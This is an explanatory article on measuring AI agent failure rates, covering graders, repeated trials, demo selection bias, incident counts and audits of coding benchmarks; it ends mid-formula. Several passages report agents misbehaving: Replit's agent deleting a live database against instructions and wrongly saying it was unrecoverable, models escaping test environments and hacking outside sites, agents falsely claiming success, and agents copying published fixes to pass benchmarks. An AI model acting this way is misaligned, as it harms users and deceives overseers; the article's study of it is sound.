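# Measuring how often AI agents fail: test cases, ground truth and repeated trials

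## What a test of an AI agent consists of

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it call tools and act over many steps. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. The software around it, called the *scaffold*, turns some of that text into action. It supplies the model with tools, runs the ones the model selects, passes back the results and repeats the cycle until the work ends. Agents repair software, search the web, operate desktop programs and answer customers. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from engineers at the AI company Anthropic, points out that testing an agent means testing the model and the scaffold together. Putting the same model in a new scaffold therefore makes a different agent, and its results may differ.

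People usually test an AI agent to learn how often it fails at some kind of work. This requires a way to tell success from failure, and repeated attempts, because the same agent may succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time. The methods are still new. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft guidance in January 2026, and its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge" and invited suggestions on which terms the field should standardise.

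### One refund, from request to verdict

Suppose an airline lets an AI agent handle cancellations. A customer writes that she is ill, cannot travel and wants a refund. Five days ago she paid $240 by credit card for an economy ticket and also bought travel insurance.

The rules for this example come from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark (a published set of test cases) that simulates the service desks of an airline and an online shop. Under the airline's written policy, a customer may cancel any booking within 24 hours of making it, or at any time if the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, the customer may cancel a business ticket, but may cancel an economy ticket only with insurance and for a reason the insurance covers, which means health or weather. Refunds go to the original payment method. Before changing anything in the booking database, the agent must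 list the details of the change and get an explicit yes from the customer.

The agent starts with the policy and its tools but no information about the customer. It asks for her user ID and booking number, then calls a lookup tool, which returns the booking record with the cabin class, purchase date, insurance and form of payment. The purchase is too old for the 24-hour rule, but insurance and illness together satisfy the other rule. The agent writes that it will cancel the whole trip and return $240 to her card, and she agrees. It then calls the cancellation tool, which marks the booking as cancelled and enters the refund. This tool doesn't check the agent's decision and would also cancel an uninsured ticket, because Yao and colleagues left some of the rules out of the tools to give the agent the freedom it would have in real use. Finally, the agent tells the customer that her refund is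 booked, and the conversation ends.

Evaluators call a test case a *task*. It consists of a starting situation, an instruction and a criterion of success. In this episode, the starting situation is a database that holds this booking among many others, and the criterion is that the booking ends up cancelled, with $240 refunded to the card and every other record unchanged. In service benchmarks, a second language model usually plays the customer, following a script that the agent cannot see. The script specifies the customer's identity, request and preferences so that the policy allows only one correct result.

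A *trial*, or run, is one attempt by an agent at one task, starting from a clean environment. Its *transcript* is the full record of messages, tool calls and results; many papers call this a trace or a trajectory. The *final state* is what the trial leaves behind, which in *τ-bench* is the contents of the database. A *grader*, which may be a test, a script, another model or a person, determines whether the trial succeeded. The *τ-bench* grader is a program that compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced, and also searches the agent's messages for facts that the customer needed.

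Before running any agent, the designer of a task needs to check that the task can be passed. The designer does this with a *reference solution*, which is a known correct solution. For the refund, it is a single cancellation of the right booking. The designer applies it to the starting database, runs the grader and expects a pass. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) automated this check for a set of telephone-support tasks in *τ²-Bench*, the successor to *τ-bench*. They also confirmed that each task counts as unsolved until every step of the solution is in place. This second check catches a grader that would pass an agent when the phone still isn't repaired.

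### Why a single question with a single answer is easier

Testing an AI agent is harder than grading a multiple-choice question, where the grader only compares a letter with an answer key. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difficulty to the environment and tools that each task requires and to results that come as free text, code or altered files.

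An agent can reach a correct refund in different ways. It can look up the customer before or after the booking, and it can ask about the illness early or late. A grader that required one sequence of tool calls would fail correct trials, so Anthropic recommends grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took. The outcome can also be one the designers didn't foresee. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy of a *τ²-bench* flight-booking task and got the customer a better result than they had planned for, but the grader counted the trial as a failure. Whether the grader was wrong depends on whether the task was to help the customer by any means the policy allowed or to apply the policy as the airline intended it.

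Mistakes also carry forward into later steps. If the agent misreads the purchase date and thinks the ticket was bought yesterday, it will apply the 24-hour rule, explain itself, get the customer's confirmation and cancel. Each later step makes sense given the first error. The insured customer qualifies anyway, so the final state is still correct. With an uninsured customer, the same mistake would lead the airline to pay money it does not owe. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an annotation of 1,794 coding-agent transcripts in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared only much later.

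A test also needs an environment, which the agent changes as it works. In a second trial on the same database, the booking would already be cancelled, so each trial needs a fresh copy. Leftovers can also help an agent unfairly. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an advantage by reading the file history from earlier trials. Outside a test, there is no fresh copy of the environment. Restoring an agent to an earlier point does not reverse a payment it has already sent, and the restored agent may send it again. Partly for such reasons, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI evaluators, does not cover agent tests in its best-practice document. It says the agent's reliability, the design of the scaffold and the configuration of the sandbox (the closed-off environment in which the agent works) need their own guidance.

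Finally, the agent reports on its own work, and the report may be false. The transcript can contain the sentence "Your refund is booked" without the database containing a refund, and vice versa. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses the term "false success" for an agent that claims completion when the environment shows otherwise. One of its examples is an airline agent that announces a $686 refund that is not in the database. Such a failure is easy to miss because the customer believes the matter is closed and stops asking.

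### A wrong verdict and a noisy estimate

An estimate of how often an agent succeeds can be wrong because trials were graded incorrectly or because, even with correct grading, there were too few of them.

The *ground truth* is the correct verdict, which a grader tries to reproduce. A *false pass* is a trial graded as a success although the agent did not do the task properly, and a *false fail* is the opposite error. A *broken task* is one whose instruction, tests or answer key make its verdicts untrustworthy. Zhu and colleagues make a similar distinction between outcome validity and task validity. Outcome validity requires that a pass from the grader mean the agent completed the task. Task validity requires that an agent be able to complete the task if, and only if, it has the ability the test is meant to measure.

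The same agent produces different results on the same task under the same settings, which is called *run-to-run variation*. The agent's model chooses its words partly at random, and so does the model that plays the customer, so two conversations about the same refund soon diverge. One success therefore doesn't show how often the agent would succeed again. For that we need the *failure rate*, the probability that a trial fails, either for one task or averaged over a stated set of tasks.

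Even a correctly graded trial does not show how often an agent succeeds. Suppose the airline hires a specialist who reads the transcript of one trial, inspects the database and establishes beyond dispute that the refund was correct. An agent that never fails would have produced this result, but so could one that handles the request properly only half the time. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) describes a single correctly graded trial as an unbiased estimate of the success rate, meaning that it is neither too high nor too low on average, but one that is noisiest when the agent succeeds about half the time. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, write that a single correct output "proves nothing". That is too strong, since a properly graded success does show that the agent can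 do the task, though not how often.

Repeating a test doesn't correct a bad grader either. Suppose the airline runs the task a thousand times, using a script that passes any trial whose closing message announces a refund. If the agent announces a refund in 950 trials, but the database contains one in only 700 of them, 250 of the passes are false. The airline has a precise estimate, 95 per cent, of how often its agent *announces* refunds. Another thousand trials would make that estimate more precise, but it would still be the wrong figure.

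Graders can be noisy as well as biased. A model may give different verdicts when it grades the same transcript twice, and averaging over many gradings reduces that noise. Averaging does not remove a consistent bias, such as a tendency to pass agents that sound confident. False passes and false fails may also cancel out, so the overall rate can be about right even when many individual verdicts are wrong. An engineer who relied on those verdicts to find out what to fix would then study some runs that had succeeded and miss some that had failed.

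Checking whether a verdict is correct requires a different test from checking whether the result would recur. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) notes that a recorded score shows only that the grader awarded credit. It tests the verdict by rerunning the benchmark's own grader on the saved output, and tests whether the result would recur by rerunning the agent five times under identical settings. How many trials are enough depends partly on what the user needs, because the chance that at least one of several trials succeeds (pass@k) can be high while the chance that all of them succeed (pass^k) is low.

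### Verifiable verdicts and three kinds of grader

A verdict is *verifiable* if a third party can check it against a stated criterion. An outsider with the criterion and the saved databases can repeat the comparison without trusting the airline or the agent. This depends on what the evaluator keeps. Sediqin and colleagues need the transcript, the grader's code and outputs that they can open offline, and they label a verdict "unverified" when they cannot reproduce it. *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, uses the word more narrowly to mean that scoring is objective and that a program can carry it out. In the wider sense, a person's verdict can also be verifiable if the criterion is clear enough. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts in the field, working independently, would reach the same verdict.

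A verifiable check can still be incorrect. The script that looks for an announced refund applies a stated criterion, and anyone can repeat its search, but the criterion is poor.

Graders fall into three broad kinds, and many evaluations combine them.

| Grader | How it might grade the refund | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Compares the final database with the expected one | Fast, cheap and repeatable; easy for outsiders to check | Rejects valid results that its author did not foresee; blind to whatever it does not compare |
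| Model | Reads the transcript and applies written criteria | Copes with free text and many valid answers; scales to many trials | Verdicts can vary; confident wording can mislead it; needs checking against people |
| Person | Studies the transcript, the database and the policy | Can weigh matters that no rule anticipates; supplies the standard for the other two | Slow and expensive; experts may disagree |

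Code is well suited to grading the refund because the result that matters is a record in a database. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the success criteria of *τ-bench* as unambiguous for this reason. Yao and colleagues, who created the benchmark, note that a matching database may be necessary for success but not sufficient, since the agent might have acted without the customer's explicit approval. The comparison shows definitively whether two databases match, but not whether the agent followed the policy.

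How much a database comparison can establish also depends on what it covers. Zhu and colleagues ask that it accept every end state a successful agent could reach and that it include records the agent should not change. If those records were left out, an agent that cancelled the right booking but also the customer's return trip to another city might pass. They also want the correct end state to be hard to reach by accident. If the customer had been uninsured, the agent should have refused the request and left the database unchanged, so an agent that did nothing would also have produced the correct end state.

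A model grader can check things the database does not record, such as whether the agent asked for confirmation or explained the refund clearly. But it reads the same closing message as the customer. Advani found that model graders treat confident closing language as evidence that the task is complete, even though false successes contain such language. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) reports that models also overlook small policy breaches in long transcripts, and sometimes mark a correct step as wrong because they infer a constraint that is not in the rules. In the refund case, a grader could miss a skipped confirmation in one trial and penalise a permitted cancellation in the next.

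People usually check the other two kinds of grader. Since expert time is scarce, Anthropic advises using code where possible and models where necessary, with human graders mainly to validate them. This validation can go out of date when the agent changes, because each new version produces different output. A grader whose errors were tolerable on one version of a refund agent may make different errors on the next. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) examines what happens when a model grader stays fixed while developers update the agent it grades.

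## What a single success, failure or incident can show

Much of what people hear about AI agents comes from single episodes, such as a company's video of its agent at work, a user's account of a month with one, or a newspaper report of an accident. One success shows that an agent can do a task, but not how often it fails, though some users never need to know that.

### When one success is enough

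In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of large numbers, each the product of two secret primes, and offered prizes for finding the primes. Much encryption relies on such numbers being hard to factor, because anyone who finds the primes can read the messages. *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (Gudipati, 2026), an entry in an online catalogue of primes, records that Eric Lu factored the 260-digit RSA-260 on 3 September 2026, breaking a record set in February 2020. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher broke Lu's record 16 days later by factoring a larger number using Claude and idle graphics processors (GPUs).

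That researcher, Stephen Weis, printed the number and its two 135-digit factors in *RSA-896* (2026), so anyone can multiply the factors and compare. You can check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, the product of those endings is 449,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 391. A computer does the full multiplication in a fraction of a second. The factors would be just as correct if Weis and Claude had failed a thousand times beforehand, and nobody has to find them again.

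An unreliable agent can still be useful if its answers are easy to check. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, independently of the others, the first success takes 1/*s* attempts on average, or 20 for an agent that succeeds 5 per cent of the time. The user pays for the computing used in failed attempts but never has to accept a wrong answer. This works only if the failed attempts do no harm.

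Multiplying the factors of RSA-260 shows that they are correct, but not how they were found. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* at first reported that Lu had seemingly used no AI, and presumed that he had tested primes at random. Lu then published a technical account, which kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* summarises in Slovak. According to this account, Lu used a known algorithm, the general number field sieve. Devin, a coding agent made by his employer, Cognition, helped to write and tune the GPU code and to organise the computation, which took about 4,900 GPU-days. We depend on Lu's account for how much of the work the agents did.

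### An agent that must act again tomorrow

The airline's refund agent is different, because a correct refund for one customer does not help the next. One success is weak evidence about the agent's failure rate, since even an agent that fails 95 per cent of the time has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding on its first try.

How strongly a video of one success supports a high success rate depends on how the developer chose what to show. Suppose a viewer wants to know whether an agent succeeds 95 per cent of the time or 5 per cent. If the developer announces one attempt in advance and shows it whatever happens, a success is 19 times as likely at the 95 per cent rate, which is a good reason to favour that rate. If the developer instead records up to twenty attempts and shows a success if there is one, an agent with the higher rate will almost certainly produce one, but an agent with the lower rate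 will too with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The video is then only about 1.6 times as likely at the higher rate. If the developer keeps recording until an attempt succeeds, the ratio falls to 1, and the video shows only that the success rate is above zero.

This selection can happen without anyone cheating. If a thousand people each try the weak agent once, about fifty of them will have a success to show others. Even a success that nobody selected does little to distinguish an agent that succeeds 95 per cent of the time from one that succeeds 70 per cent of the time, because it is only about 1.4 times as likely from the better agent. That difference would matter a great deal to an airline. Narrowing the range of plausible success rates takes repeated trials, from which statisticians calculate confidence bounds.

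### Devin on show and in use

Cognition introduced Devin in March 2024 as an autonomous software engineer and published a video of it earning money on Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks* reports an objection from the software developer Carl Brown, who said Devin had not completed the advertised job but had generated errors in its own code and then fixed them. The person who had posted the job supported him. If Brown was right, the video didn't show even one success at the advertised job, and viewers who thought it did had accepted a false pass.

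Three developers at the research company Answer.AI then used Devin for a month and recorded every task. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025) reports that the first two tasks succeeded. Devin copied data from the note-taking program Notion into a Google spreadsheet and built a tracker of planetary positions. If the team had stopped there, they would have reported two successes out of two. After 20 tasks, they counted 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 inconclusive results, so only one of the other 18 tasks was a success. They found no pattern that predicted which tasks would work.

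The list of tasks shows how much such a count depends on grading. TweakTown's figure of 85 per cent includes the three inconclusive tasks as failures. If they are not counted as failures, the rate is 70 per cent. One of the three asked for several applications in a single deployment on the hosting service Railway, which Railway does not support. Devin spent over a day on it and invented features that didn't exist. If Devin was supposed to notice that the request was impossible, the trial failed; otherwise, the task was broken. In another task, Devin made a colour theme for a website that appeared to work, until the tester tried to change it and found that the colours came from the default theme. A quick check would have wrongly counted this as a success. The testers were also lenient at times. They counted some research on a chat bot as a success although its code was not fully correct, because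 they had wanted only the general idea.

*Testing Devin* (tuliren, 2024) reports a similar experience from a second user, who gave Devin 10 tasks on a chat application and got one full success and one partial one, at a cost of $212. Neither test repeated a task from a clean start, so Devin might have succeeded at a failed task on a second try. Selection can also make an agent look worse, because disappointed customers have a reason to write. Still, unlike a video of one task, a list of all the tasks, including failures, supports a rough estimate of the success rate for that kind of work.

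The estimate is now out of date. The Decoder's *AI coding agent Devin maker Cognition more than doubles its valuation* (2026) reports Cognition's own figure of a tenfold rise in business use of Devin during 2026, and by September Devin was helping Lu with RSA-260. More use doesn't establish a particular success rate, but the figures from January 2025 shouldn't be applied to the present product.

### What users feel and what a clock measures

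The Answer.AI team judged each task as it finished. People who instead give an overall impression of a tool can be wrong, even about work they did themselves. Researchers at METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, found this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then chose at random, for each task, whether the developer could use AI tools. Most used the code editor Cursor with the Claude models of the time.

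Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. The times they had recorded for each piece of work showed that it had added 19 per cent. Outside economists had predicted a 39 per cent cut, and outside machine-learning specialists 38 per cent. The experiment measured how long people took when working with AI tools, so it gives no failure rate for any agent. But it does show that a developer who sincerely says "this saves me a fifth of my time" may be losing time, because nobody experiences the same piece of work both with the tool and without it. Random assignment supplies that comparison, and listing the work in advance prevents anyone from leaving out the cases that went badly.

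The slowdown did not show whether later tools would also slow developers down. METR (2026) repeated the experiment, starting in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten who returned from the first study, AI now cut the time by an estimated 18 per cent, with a confidence interval from a 38 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase. For the newcomers, the estimate was a 4 per cent cut, with an interval from a 15 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase. Both intervals include no effect, but METR had a more serious reason to distrust the estimates. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also put people off.

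The study probably understated AI's benefit because the work on which AI would have helped most was missing. This is the opposite of the selection bias in a demonstration video. METR thought AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, makes the much stronger claim that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He bases this on Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. His calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with it. Becker and colleagues had avoided counting code because AI can make programs longer without getting more work done.

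### Incidents are failures without a number of trials

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted the live database of an application he was building, although he had told it to change nothing. The agent also told him, wrongly, that the data could not be restored. One report like this proves that the failure can happen and shows how bad it can be. It is also enough to act on. Replit announced that it would keep test databases separate from live ones, which is sensible however rare such deletions are.

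By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Readers might like to turn that number into a failure rate, but they lack the other half of the fraction. If the 19 cases were all the failures in 10,000 runs, about one run in 500 went wrong. In 100 million runs, it would be about one in five million. The number of published cases is the product of four quantities:

published cases = runs × failure rate × share of failures noticed × share of those published

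If customers start using a company's agent ten times as much, the company should expect ten times as many incidents even if the agent is no less reliable. A rising count may also mean that people are looking harder for incidents or that the company has become more open about them.

Recent incidents show that the last two shares can be well below one. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI's staff did not realise that their models had escaped a second time from a test environment until Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, disclosed in July 2026 that unknown models had hacked it. Fortune (2026) later reported that the activity was more widespread than people had believed. Some of the evidence came from a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University, which showed tens of thousands of requests to a single news address. A company may also notice a failure and not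 disclose it. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki for programmers, reportedly making more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI had not disclosed this because it considered the case similar to ones it had already shared. It has since said that standards for sharing such incidents are overdue.

The wiki also shows that the count depends on what one calls a case, since thousands of unwanted edits can make up a single incident. Several incidents may also have one cause. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Meta and Anthropic both traced break-ins by their models to the same mistake by a contractor, Irregular, which had left test systems connected to the internet. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* adds that the companies also blamed very hard or impossible problems, which led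 the agents to cheat. A failure rate measured under those conditions might differ greatly from the rate in ordinary office work.

Comparing developers by their incidents is riskier still. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports a developer publishes about a new model, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. METR could include only incidents that someone had described in enough detail, and even then it found many public accounts too thin to grade easily. A company that publishes more about its failures will therefore have more cases on the list, so the counts don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's.

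Incident reports are still hard to replace for discovering *how* agents fail, because a test suite contains only the situations its designers thought of. Meta told a model to hack a fictitious company inside a test, and the model broke into a real company whose website used the same name. Few designers would have thought to check for that before it happened. Evaluators could also turn the impossible request to Railway into a task that the agent should pass only by explaining that the request can't be met. Once they have turned a report into a task, they can run it as often as they like and count the successes as well as the failures.

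## Audits of coding benchmarks

Turning an incident into a task helps only if the grader then gives correct verdicts. Engineers who checked the best-known coding benchmarks task by task have judged hundreds of tasks to be broken, even though code looks like the easiest work to grade because a computer can run it. For example, a test can call a square root function with 9 and check that it returns 3, and the result will be the same however confidently the agent reports success.

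### How SWE-bench turns a project's history into tasks

On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, people report a bug or ask for a feature by opening an *issue*. Someone then proposes a code change, called a *pull request*, which the project's maintainers merge if they approve. The pull request often includes new tests, so that nobody can reintroduce the bug without noticing.

To build the benchmark in *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the new tests on the code before and after the human fix, and kept only the tasks in which at least one test changed from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

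The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the human fix, but not the tests. When the agent finishes, the grader runs the fail-to-pass tests, which failed before the human fix and passed after it, to check whether the agent resolved the issue. It also runs regression tests, which passed both before and after the human fix, to check that the agent hasn't broken anything else. The trial succeeds only if all the tests pass. The typical task has about 50 regression tests, but 60 per cent of tasks have only one fail-to-pass test, so a single test often decides whether the issue counts as resolved.

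The human fix serves as the reference solution, and tasks were selected only if it passed the tests. Each task's grader is therefore known to accept one correct solution, but not others. The tests were written to check one particular fix, so checking for its function names and error messages did no harm, but an agent that solves the problem differently may fail them. The issue is also a poor specification, because maintainers often settle what they want in a long discussion that the agent never sees. The tests also don't show whether the maintainers would accept the agent's code, which takes an expert to judge.

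OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. A user reported that a function accepted a setting called "copy" but ignored it, and asked whether he was missing something. The test requires the function to warn that the setting is obsolete, in the exact words the maintainers agreed on while discussing the fix. An agent that made the setting work would fail, and one that added a warning would still have to guess the wording.

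### The screening of 2024

OpenAI used SWE-bench to judge how well its models could work on their own, and suspected that tasks like this one made the models look weaker than they were. It had 93 experienced Python developers review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how incomplete the issue was and on how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI kept the highest of the three ratings and discarded any task with a 2, a 3 or another major flaw.

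The developers objected to the issue text in 38.3 per cent of tasks and to the tests in 61.1 per cent. OpenAI discarded 68.3 per cent of the tasks and, with the creators of SWE-bench, chose the 500 in SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

The figure of 68.3 per cent overstates how many tasks were broken, because one harsh reviewer could remove a task. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10 per cent of sound tasks, independently of the others, three reviewers will discard 1 − 0.9³, or 27 per cent, of them. OpenAI accepted such losses to be more confident about the tasks it kept.

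With the best scaffold OpenAI tried, GPT-4o solved 33.2 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16 per cent of the original benchmark. Verified contains a larger share of easy tasks, which explains part of the increase. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as would happen if the reviewers had removed tasks that agents could not pass. If the 500 tasks in Verified are typical of those that survived review, the two scores imply that GPT-4o passed roughly 8 per cent of the discarded tasks, so some tasks that reviewers called broken can still be passed.

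### The tasks that o3 did not reliably solve

By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9 per cent, only six points higher than six months earlier. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the agents or the tasks, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they raised. They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4 per cent).

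That share is higher than it would be for Verified as a whole, because unfair tests make agents fail and are therefore more common among the tasks that agents fail. The 82 tasks are about 16 per cent of all 500.

The true share may be higher, because this audit left out the other 362 tasks. A task whose tests check too little is easy to pass, so it would rarely have been among the 138 audited. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that found insufficient tests in 5.2 per cent of Verified tasks.

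All 82 flawed tasks had passed the 2024 screening, even though any one of three developers could have removed them. Careful reading had not been enough to catch the flaws, but in 2026 OpenAI's reviewers could use 64 runs of each task to decide where to look.

### Fixes that models remember

The human fixes are public, and developers train models on public code, so a model may have seen a task's answer before it is tested. This is called *contamination*. Jimenez and colleagues saw little sign of it in 2023. Most of the models they tested did about equally well on issues resolved before and after the start of that year. But even the best model solved only about 5 per cent of the tasks in that comparison, so few successes could have come from memory.

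By 2026 there was much stronger evidence that models had memorized some tasks. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in Verified, for up to 15 turns each. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of the problem. Gemini 3 Flash recited a fix to the username rules in Django, a toolkit for building websites, when given only the task's ID number. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5 had seen the answers and might have given them away in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks. The examples show that all three models remember some fixes, but not how many.

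When an agent passes a task by recalling the fix, the code is correct and the grader is right to accept it. But it is a mistake to use that result to predict how often the agent will fail on bugs that nobody has fixed yet. Contamination therefore damages what Zhu and colleagues call task validity, because an agent can pass without having the ability the task is meant to test.

Memory is especially useful on tasks with unfair tests. One Django task requires a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. A good programmer working only from the issue would probably have failed, but GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had introduced a parameter of that name around version 4.1. OpenAI gives this as an example from 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved although the auditors had considered them almost impossible.

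Scores have since exceeded 83.6 per cent, the highest possible if all 82 flawed tasks were impossible. On 1 September 2026, the *SWE-bench Verified* results page from Vals AI, a company that tests models, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97 per cent. That is 15 failures in 500 tasks, so the agent passed at least 67 of the 82. It probably passed some of them from memory, and newer agents may also be better at guessing what a hidden test requires. Either way, the 3 per cent failure rate is not a reliable estimate of how often the agent fails to fix bugs. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores are too close to the maximum to tell the models apart.

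### SWE-Bench Pro and four kinds of flaw

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent both contamination and unfair tests. They took public code only from projects with "copyleft" licences, because they expected the licence conditions to discourage companies from training on it, and they bought private code from start-ups. Of the 1,865 tasks, 731 are public, 276 come from the start-ups and 858 remain unpublished. The human fixes are also larger, changing an average of 107 lines in four files, compared with 33 lines in one or two files in SWE-bench.

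To make the tests fairer, people rewrote each problem description, added a list of requirements drawn from the tests, and named any particular functions the tests called. GPT-5 solved 25.9 per cent of the public tasks with these additions and 8.4 per cent without them. Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to the additions preventing false fails. This is plausible, but the agent can also use the requirements to work out what to build, so some of the difference may come from the tasks being easier.

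OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the company's July 2026 audit of the public tasks. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and agents' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 twice. In one review, agents built on Codex, its coding agent, inspected each project and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of five months earlier. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so both counts omit any broken tasks among them.

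OpenAI sorted the problems into four kinds. An *overly strict test* enforces details of the solution that aren't in the instruction. In one Verified task, the agent has to change pylint, a program that checks Python code, so that its diagrams show variable types. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the instruction. If an agent produces correct diagrams but gives its function another name, the tests hit an import error and the result is a false fail.

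An *underspecified prompt* is an instruction that leaves out something the tests require and the agent could not reasonably infer. One human fix to the algebra library SymPy resolved three issues, but the task built from it describes only one. Agents often fixed that issue and then failed the tests for the other two, and these failures are also false fails.

*Low-coverage tests* check too little of what the instruction asks for, so incomplete work can pass. One task in Pro asks for a change to the forum software NodeBB so that people can register with an invitation and no email address. The tests always supply an email address, so an agent that left the address compulsory could get a false pass.

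A *misleading prompt* directs the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests. In a task from Open Library, an online catalogue of books, the instruction shows table-of-contents lines that begin with one space, but the hidden tests require two. An agent that copies the examples exactly gets a false fail.

Some tasks produce both errors. Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, had a bug that made its "is not one of" rule behave like "is one of". The maintainers later fixed it, but a task in Pro uses the tests from before the fix, so an agent that writes the rule correctly fails and one that repeats the bug passes. The reference solution also contains the bug and therefore passes.

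### From 23.3 to 80.3 per cent

The top score on Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, even though about 30 per cent of its public tasks were broken. If broken tasks were impossible to pass, no score could exceed about 70 per cent. An agent that scores 80.3 per cent on 731 tasks fails 144. Even if all 144 were broken, the agent would still have passed 56 of the 200 broken tasks that the agent-assisted review found, or 105 of the 249 that the engineers found.

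Low-coverage tests explain some of these passes, because they make a task easier. How agents passed the others can only be inferred. An agent may guess an unstated requirement from the rest of the project's code. It may also have memorized the fix, although this was probably less common on Pro than on Verified, because in February OpenAI had found fewer and milder cases of contamination on Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

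An agent may also find the published fix during the trial. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1 per cent on Pro, but 73.0 per cent when researchers at the software company Cursor cut off its access to the web and to later versions of the code. A model used to review the transcripts labelled 63 per cent of the original successes as using a fix the agent had found. The score fell by only 14 points, so Claude could evidently have solved many of those tasks without the published fix. NIST describes similar behaviour on SWE-bench Verified. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models copied solutions.

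The rise from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent also compares different set-ups. The lower figure matches the score that Deng and colleagues recorded for GPT-5 at its medium setting, with limits of 50 turns and $2. At its high setting, GPT-5 scored 25.9 per cent under those limits but 41.8 per cent in their main results, where they mention only the turn limit. Wombatech, which compared published scores, attributes the 80.3 per cent to Claude Fable 5 on Anthropic's own scaffold. The best score on Scale's standard scaffold was then 59.1 per cent. By September, according to Morph, which sells coding tools, the best scores were 89.9 per cent as reported by developers and 61.5 per cent on Scale's public leaderboard. Agents almost certainly improved during those eight months, but new scaffolds, larger budgets and copied fixes also contributed to the 57-point rise, and these figures do not show how much each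 factor added.

Datacurve, which publishes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, tried to measure the grader's errors directly. VentureBeat reports that it took 30 random tasks from Pro, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a model judge whether the code really solved the problem. Pro's tests accepted 8.5 per cent of the wrong solutions and rejected 24 per cent of the correct ones. If an agent truly solves a share *s* of the tasks, those error rates give

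measured score = 0.76 × *s* + 0.085 × (1 − *s*)

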